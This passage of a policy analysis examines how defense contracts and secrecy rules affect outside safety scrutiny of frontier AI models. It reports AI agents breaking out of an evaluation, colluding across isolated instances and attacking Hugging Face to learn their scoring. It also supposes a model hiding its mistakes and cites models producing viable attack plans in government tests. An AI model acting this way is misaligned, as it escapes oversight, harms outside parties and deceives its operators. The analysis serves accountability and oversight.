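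Supporters of security contracts could hope for a similar sequence, in which the Department tries out controls on a few labs, learns which controls slow research more than they help, and gives Congress a tested standard to write into law. Without those trials, Congress might have to choose between a vague standard and a detailed one that nobody has used on a training cluster.

Terence Daintith was more critical in *Regulation by Contract* (1979). He was concerned that ministers could use public money to impose a policy without asking Parliament for the power. Britain's Labour government had used its contracts to hold down private-sector pay. Companies that broke its pay limits could lose government business, although Parliament had not made the limits compulsory. The government gave up the sanctions in December 1978, after losing a House of Commons vote over them.

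The same objection applies to AI contracts. Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger argue in *Procurement as Policy* (2019) that agencies make important policy choices when they buy machine-learning systems, but do so through a process designed for purchasing, with little public participation or expert debate. Negotiators who agree to let 300 people copy a model's weights are deciding how much risk the public will bear, and the public may never learn how many people have that access.

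A contract rule is also easy to reverse. President Johnson's 1965 order on equal opportunity at federal contractors lasted almost 60 years, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The Trump administration now uses contracts to enforce its own employment policies. *Contractor FCA Risk After DEI Order Survives Court Challenge* (Fritzinger, Leonard and Prosen, 2026) reports that these efforts have avoided further court scrutiny for now. A president who cared less about theft could drop a security requirement just as easily. Such a reversal may be less likely because theft is less divisive than employment policy, but labs would lobby for relief whenever a rule became expensive.

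A buyer also has different priorities from a regulator. Officials who need a model for a military operation will be reluctant to suspend it over a failed security test. They may also use bargaining power meant for security to get something else they want. Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, pointed out that in the Anthropic case the Department invoked a rarely used security law instead of using the ordinary ways to end a business relationship. A separate agency that did not use the models would find it easier to be strict, though it might understand them less well.

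Courts set some limits on what the government can demand as a buyer. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996), the federal appeals court in Washington struck down President Clinton's order barring federal contracts with employers that permanently replaced strikers. It held that the order regulated labor relations in a way federal labor law did not allow. No comparable statute governs the security of model weights, so a lab would have a weaker case. The Department's legal position would still be stronger if it asked for protection of the models it buys and the originals behind them than if it tried to control everything the lab does.

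Congress could combine the two approaches by letting labs work under the section 1513 framework for a year or two, then making it binding on every developer above the FRONTIER Act's computing threshold. A lab could then no longer avoid the standard by turning down defense work, and a dispute over military use would not release it from the duty to guard its weights. The Department would first have to publish enough of its security terms for lawmakers to judge them, without revealing each lab's weaknesses.

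## Secrecy from defense ties and outside safety scrutiny

Defense work requires a lab to keep military information secret, and some of the secrecy rules also cover facts about how safe its models are. Since August 2026, the government has also kept confidential the framework it uses to examine the most capable commercial models before release. As a result, outside evaluators, journalists and regulators may not learn of problems that affect people far beyond the military.

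### What the secrecy rules cover

Employees who receive a clearance sign a nondisclosure agreement, Standard Form 312, before seeing classified information. They promise not to reveal it to anyone unauthorized, a promise that lasts for life unless the government releases them. If they are unsure whether something is classified, they must ask before disclosing it. The form doesn't stop them from discussing unclassified tests of the lab's commercial models, although their employment contracts might.

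People with access to the most sensitive intelligence sign a further agreement to submit anything they write that describes or draws on that intelligence, even a novel, for prepublication review. The agency is supposed to answer within 30 working days. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's book profits because he had skipped the review, although the government did not claim that the book contained secrets. A researcher writing about unrelated work needs no review but may submit the article anyway to be safe.

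Under the NISPOM rule, a cleared company needs approval to publish even unclassified information about a classified contract. It can usually disclose that the contract exists and describe its subject in general terms.

A defense clause traditionally numbered DFARS 252.204-7000 extends this to unclassified work. Contracting officers use it when a contractor will handle or produce unclassified information that may be too sensitive to release to the public. The contractor may not share information about the contract or any related program outside the company unless the contracting officer approves in writing, the information is already public, or the officer has determined in writing that the project is fundamental research. The contractor must request approval at least 10 business days before the planned release, but the clause sets no deadline for an answer.

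Suppose the hypothetical lab adapts a model for the Department of Defense and discovers that the adapted version hides its mistakes from users. The clause would require the lab to get approval before showing the finding to an outside evaluator, even one who had promised confidentiality. If the lab found the same flaw while testing the original model for commercial customers, it could normally publish the result. But the words "related program" are vague, so a cautious lawyer might tell the lab to seek approval in that case too.

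The clause does not apply automatically to other transaction agreements (OTAs), such as the labs' 2025 awards. An OTA can contain a narrower or broader restriction, but the government has redacted too much of the labs' agreements for outsiders to tell what restrictions they contain.

When the government tests a model, it can classify the questions, the scores or both. The lab can still run its own unclassified tests of the same abilities and publish the results. Nuclear weapons are an exception because the government interprets the Atomic Energy Act as making information about their design secret from the moment anyone creates it. A lab that tested its model's knowledge of nuclear bomb design could therefore produce answers that its staff could not lawfully share.

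### Models that only the government can use

When labs release a new model, they usually publish a system card, which describes the model's abilities, test results and known risks. They publish much less about models made for the government.

Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) announced models available only to agencies that work in classified environments. Anthropic said the models had undergone the same rigorous safety testing as its others, but the announcement gave no results. Anthropic also said they refuse less often when handling classified information. This is sensible for intelligence analysts, but the refusal rates in a commercial model's system card may not apply to the government version. OpenAI and xAI also advertised custom national security models in 2025, with similarly little detail.

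California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act might require a developer to publish a report on a model it supplies to the government. The law requires a report when a developer deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one, and deployment includes supplying a model to a single outside customer. A developer could argue that its government version is not substantially modified and so needs no new report. If it does publish one, it can redact whatever it must to protect national security or comply with federal law, but it has to describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

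The public has also lost a standard for judging how agencies use these models. The Biden administration published a companion framework to NSM-25 that prohibited some uses of AI and required extra checks on others. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) criticizes NSPM-11 for having no equivalent. Even an outsider who learned how an agency was using a model would now find it harder to tell whether the agency had broken its own rules.

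### The June 2026 order and its confidential framework

President Trump's June 2 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, affects commercial models even if their developers have no defense contract. It requires agencies to create a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Agencies can share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

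Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) pointed out that the order did not classify the voluntary framework for giving the government early access to models. Officials still decided not to publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), much of the industry didn't know which models the framework covered or which "trusted partners" would get early access. A small lab could therefore be training a model without knowing whether the government would expect to see it.

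The order requires the framework to include confidentiality and nondisclosure terms. These seem meant to protect a developer's secrets from officials who examine its model, not to prevent the developer from discussing its own tests. It is unclear whether companies also accepted limits on what they may say, because the framework's text is confidential. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither the companies nor the government must release the results or disclose who took part. OpenAI's Sam Altman voluntarily disclosed that his company had submitted its Astra model.

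The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the records on September 1. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government declined to produce key documents despite an agreement with the nonprofit that month. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's October 30 list of 30 withheld records, which total 60 pages:

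- the framework itself, seven pages long and dated July 31
- a seven-page draft executive order from May that discusses legal authority
- 28 emails and letters, 46 pages in all, telling labs which partners could have early access to a model

The government withheld the framework partly under the exemption for classified information, although the order had not classified it. It said it took the partners' names from confidential customer lists. The earliest of those messages dates from June 25, so the government was already helping to choose who got early access more than a month before officials finished the framework. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the refusal.

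Allen (2026) writes in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, a page announcing the suit, that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release their products. This claim goes further than the order, which denies agencies the power to require a license. But a company that depends on government business might not feel free to ignore an objection, and outsiders cannot tell how voluntary the process is without the text.

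### Testing in classified settings

The government was testing models in secret before the June order. NSM-25 had called on the Energy Department and other agencies to run safety tests in classified settings, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). In May 2026, the Commerce Department's testing center signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that also support classified testing. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with weakened safeguards or none, which show what a model can do if someone defeats its protections.

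The center is supposed to lead unclassified evaluations, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the center's new name, so it could publish much of its work. But the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that the center had stopped publishing its research and that officials had asked its staff to report informally to the White House. In late November, the center's website still featured an assessment of a Chinese model, GLM-5.2.

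Classification can't explain why the center is silent about unclassified tests. The center has a budget of only $10 million a year and no permanent director, so understaffing may be part of the reason. Two former officials described the new reporting arrangement anonymously, and the White House did not answer AP's specific questions about the center.

### Who can no longer check

An outside evaluation group needs a sponsor, a facility clearance and cleared staff to examine a classified model or its test results. MeriTalk reports that Representative Josh Gottheimer argues such groups lack the clearances and capacity to replace government reviews. They can still test the commercial version, but they might miss a flaw introduced in adapting it for classified use.

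**Foreign safety institutes.** Altman has said that working closely with safety institutes in the United States, Britain and elsewhere will become more important as models improve. A lab can give a foreign institute its commercial model, subject to export controls, but can't pass on a classified American test result. The US government would have to share the result under an agreement with the other country. An ally that relied on its own tests might not know that the Americans had found a more serious problem.

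**Journalists.** In *Declaration of Justin Hendrix*, Hendrix (2026) supported Protect Democracy's suit as editor of Tech Policy Press, a nonprofit publication that covers AI governance. Reporters can't count on a records request to find out whether the government warned a company about a model before its release, though they can still use public records, interviews and their own tests.

California requires developers to report critical safety incidents to its emergency services office. These reports could not include classified details, so the state might receive only a vague account of an incident on a military network. Josh Becker, a California state senator, filed a declaration in the records suit.

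The objections come from across the political spectrum. More than two dozen organizations, including the consumer group Public Citizen and the free-market R Street Institute, signed Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). According to Semafor, they argued that the government has a basic responsibility to explain how it reviews frontier models before wide deployment. They asked for the review rules, which are much less sensitive than the test questions or the flaws that testers find.

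### What protects a cleared whistleblower

An employee who sees a classified safety problem can report it to certain officials, and several statutes protect him from retaliation if he does.

| Law | Who may receive the report | Where the protection stops |
|---|---|---|
| 10 U.S.C. § 4701, for defense contractors' employees | Congress, inspectors general, GAO, defense contract officials, law enforcement, courts, or company staff who investigate misconduct | It excludes disclosures about work for intelligence agencies |
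| 50 U.S.C. § 3234, for intelligence contractors' employees | The Director of National Intelligence, inspectors general, agency leaders and the intelligence committees | The President provides for enforcement, so the employee has no clear right to sue under it |
| 50 U.S.C. § 3341(j), against retaliation through a clearance | Officials entitled to receive the report | Appeals stay within the executive branch |
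| California's frontier AI act, for staff who manage serious risks | The state attorney general, federal authorities or responsible managers | It can't authorize giving classified information to the state |

Under section 4701, an employee can report lawbreaking, gross mismanagement or waste connected with a defense contract, or a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. An inspector general investigates complaints of retaliation. The agency can order the company to rehire the employee and pay lost wages, and the employee can sue if the agency refuses. The company can't make employees waive these rights in a nondisclosure agreement. But the statute refers to contracts and grants, so someone working under an OTA might first have to prove that it covers them.

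The requirement that a danger be specific could be hard to meet in AI safety. An engineer who had seen a military model invent a hospital's location could point to a specific danger. A colleague who believed the same model might someday deceive its operators would have a weaker case, even if he was right to worry.

None of these laws protects someone who gives classified information to a journalist, an uncleared evaluator or the public. He could lose his clearance and face prosecution, and the courts have not accepted the public interest as a defense under the Espionage Act. A whistleblower who reports to Congress must use secure channels, and the staff member who receives the details needs a clearance. If the responsible officials dismiss his warning, he still cannot lawfully publish the classified evidence.

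### The case for secrecy

Publishing some findings would help attackers. A detailed report that a model can break into a certain type of power-station controller might show criminals what to attack and which model to use. Publishing a benchmark's questions could also ruin it, because developers might train on them, deliberately or by accident. A Semafor columnist writes that early knowledge of a model's hacking abilities could give the government a strategic advantage, which it would want to keep private.

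This is a good reason to withhold test questions, unpatched software flaws and some scores, but a weaker one for withholding the framework's general rules. The columnist also thinks the government isn't hiding much, because nobody yet knows how to certify an AI model as safe. If so, publishing those seven pages, with any sensitive details removed, should do little harm.

Cleared evaluators can also run tests that no one else can. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes the best example. The company wanted to know whether its Claude models could help someone build a nuclear weapon, but it lacked the secret knowledge to judge their answers. In April 2024, it began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons.

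NNSA staff spent a year probing Claude in a secure environment. They wrote a list of warning signs that distinguish dangerous conversations from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The list's classification level allowed them to share it with Anthropic's team, which used it to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations automatically. To test the classifier without exposing customers' data or nuclear secrets, Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial prompts from NNSA examples. NNSA confirmed that the labels were right.

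The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful test prompts and flagged no harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. These figures imply that about 73% of the test prompts were harmful, whereas dangerous nuclear conversations are rare in real use. A test with so few harmless prompts could easily understate false alarms, and after deployment the classifier flagged some innocent conversations about news from the Middle East. Anthropic publicly reported that problem too, and planned to share its approach with other companies.

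Outsiders can't check the NNSA's secret tests, but they can examine the published method and error rates, and other labs can build similar protection. The case is strong evidence that classified testing can improve a commercial model, but it depended on officials choosing to write a shareable version of what they knew, which the June order does not require.

Congress and inspectors general provide a further check. Members of Congress can see classified information without a clearance, GAO has cleared auditors, and inspectors general can demand records from their agencies. A committee could learn that an agency had ignored a bad test result, question the officials in private and cut the program's funding without revealing the flaw to an enemy.

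These overseers also have limits. The executive branch often decides in practice which members of Congress hear about its most sensitive programs, and those members can't freely repeat what they learn. The Secretary of Defense can block an inspector general's investigation to protect certain national security matters, although Congress must be told. President Trump dismissed the Defense Department's inspector general and more than a dozen others in January 2025. He has also told contractors to coordinate with the White House when Congress asks about their work. Overseers with few AI specialists might not know which tests to ask about.

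Gottheimer's American AI Security Act would make the NSA a stronger check on developers. According to MeriTalk, the agency would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension. A developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. Such a review could stop a dangerous release even if the public never saw the results, but the public would have to trust that the NSA had asked the right questions.

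### What the Hugging Face investigation required

From July 11 to 13, 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. On August 26, OpenAI published a technical report, and the evaluation nonprofit METR and the safety group Redwood Research published their own findings. METR reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. It concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation scored them, not to steal the answers.

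Suppose OpenAI had been running the same evaluation under a classified contract.

| What happened | Could it have happened with a classified evaluation? |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face disclosed the attack | Probably, because it had its own records and no duty of secrecy to the Department |
| OpenAI identified its agents as the attackers | Yes, but it might have needed approval to tell Hugging Face or the public |
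| METR and Redwood investigated | Only with cleared staff, a sponsor and access to approved systems |
| The investigators published how the agents had behaved | Only after a government review, and perhaps without the messages or the description of the test |
| Other researchers checked the account | Only from the published text and whatever traces remained on public systems |

A review could also have delayed publication past the time when the findings were most useful. If METR had submitted its report on August 26 and the agency had taken 30 working days, the public would have seen it on about October 8, five weeks after OpenAI began releasing Astra on September 3.

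The attack became public partly because it had a victim outside OpenAI. If agents had escaped from one classified system into another, secrecy rules would have bound the owners of both systems. The public might never have learned that the agents could cooperate in this way, even if the same model was already on sale.

OpenAI could also have refused to give outside groups its records. According to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, OpenAI and other companies later disclosed more breakouts, often weeks or months after they occurred and sometimes only because independent researchers had found them. Removing government secrecy would therefore not guarantee prompt disclosure. But classification would add a legal barrier to disclosure and make it riskier for an employee to correct a company's misleading account.

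### Designs that allow both secrecy and scrutiny

The government could clear a small number of outside evaluators and sponsor their access to classified models. It already relies on cleared researchers at RAND and other independent organizations for sensitive studies. The evaluators would need access to both the commercial and government versions of a model to check what had changed. Fixed-term contracts would make them harder to dismiss over an unfavorable result, and a written right of appeal would let them take their findings to an inspector general and the relevant committees if the agency ignored them.

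The auditors that companies hire under the White House accord could do some of this work, although the accord sets no common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Those auditors would need a separate arrangement to access classified systems. Many good evaluators are foreign citizens and could not take part in cleared testing, so it should supplement open testing of the commercial model, not replace it.

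Agencies could also publish an unclassified summary of every classified safety test. GAO showed how to do this in November, when it reported on covert tests of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*, all four gave information that could help someone carry out an attack, and experts confirmed that the models' plans were viable. GAO published the general findings but withheld its prompts, the attack recipes and which model received which scenario.

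Readers learned that the safeguards could fail, but not how to defeat them. The drawback was that customers couldn't tell which model had produced which plan. GAO could test these products without telling their developers because anyone can use them, but uncleared testers can't do this with Claude Gov.

A useful summary of a classified test would give the model's version, the general type of danger, whether the tester had removed the model's safeguards, how serious the result was, and whether anyone had confirmed a fix. Officials should agree on this format before the test, when they don't yet know whether the result will embarrass them. The executive order on classification forbids classifying information to hide mistakes or prevent embarrassment, and people with authorized access can challenge a classification. A 30-day limit on reviewing the summary would help, since a summary is of little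 use if it appears after the model has been replaced.

A lab can protect its freedom to publish by negotiating a term before it signs a defense agreement. The term could say:

- **Commercial models:** The lab may publish safety tests and incidents involving its commercial models, and share them with evaluators and regulators, unless the information is classified or the Department has identified it in writing as controlled unclassified information (CUI).
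- **Shared flaws:** If classified work reveals a flaw that also exists in a commercial model, the Department has a fixed number of days to approve a description that the lab can use to fix the model and warn customers.
- **Government versions:** The lab publishes a short system card for each one, or states that it has withheld a card for security reasons.
- **Employees:** Staff have the protections of section 4701 even if the agreement is an OTA.

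The Department could accept the first point under its existing rules. The DFARS clause lets a contracting officer approve a release in writing, so the officer could approve whole categories of safety information on the day the contract begins. The second point would be harder to negotiate because the Department might want to use a flaw against an adversary before the lab repairs it. The agreement should name a senior official to decide such cases and set a date by which the lab can fix its commercial model.
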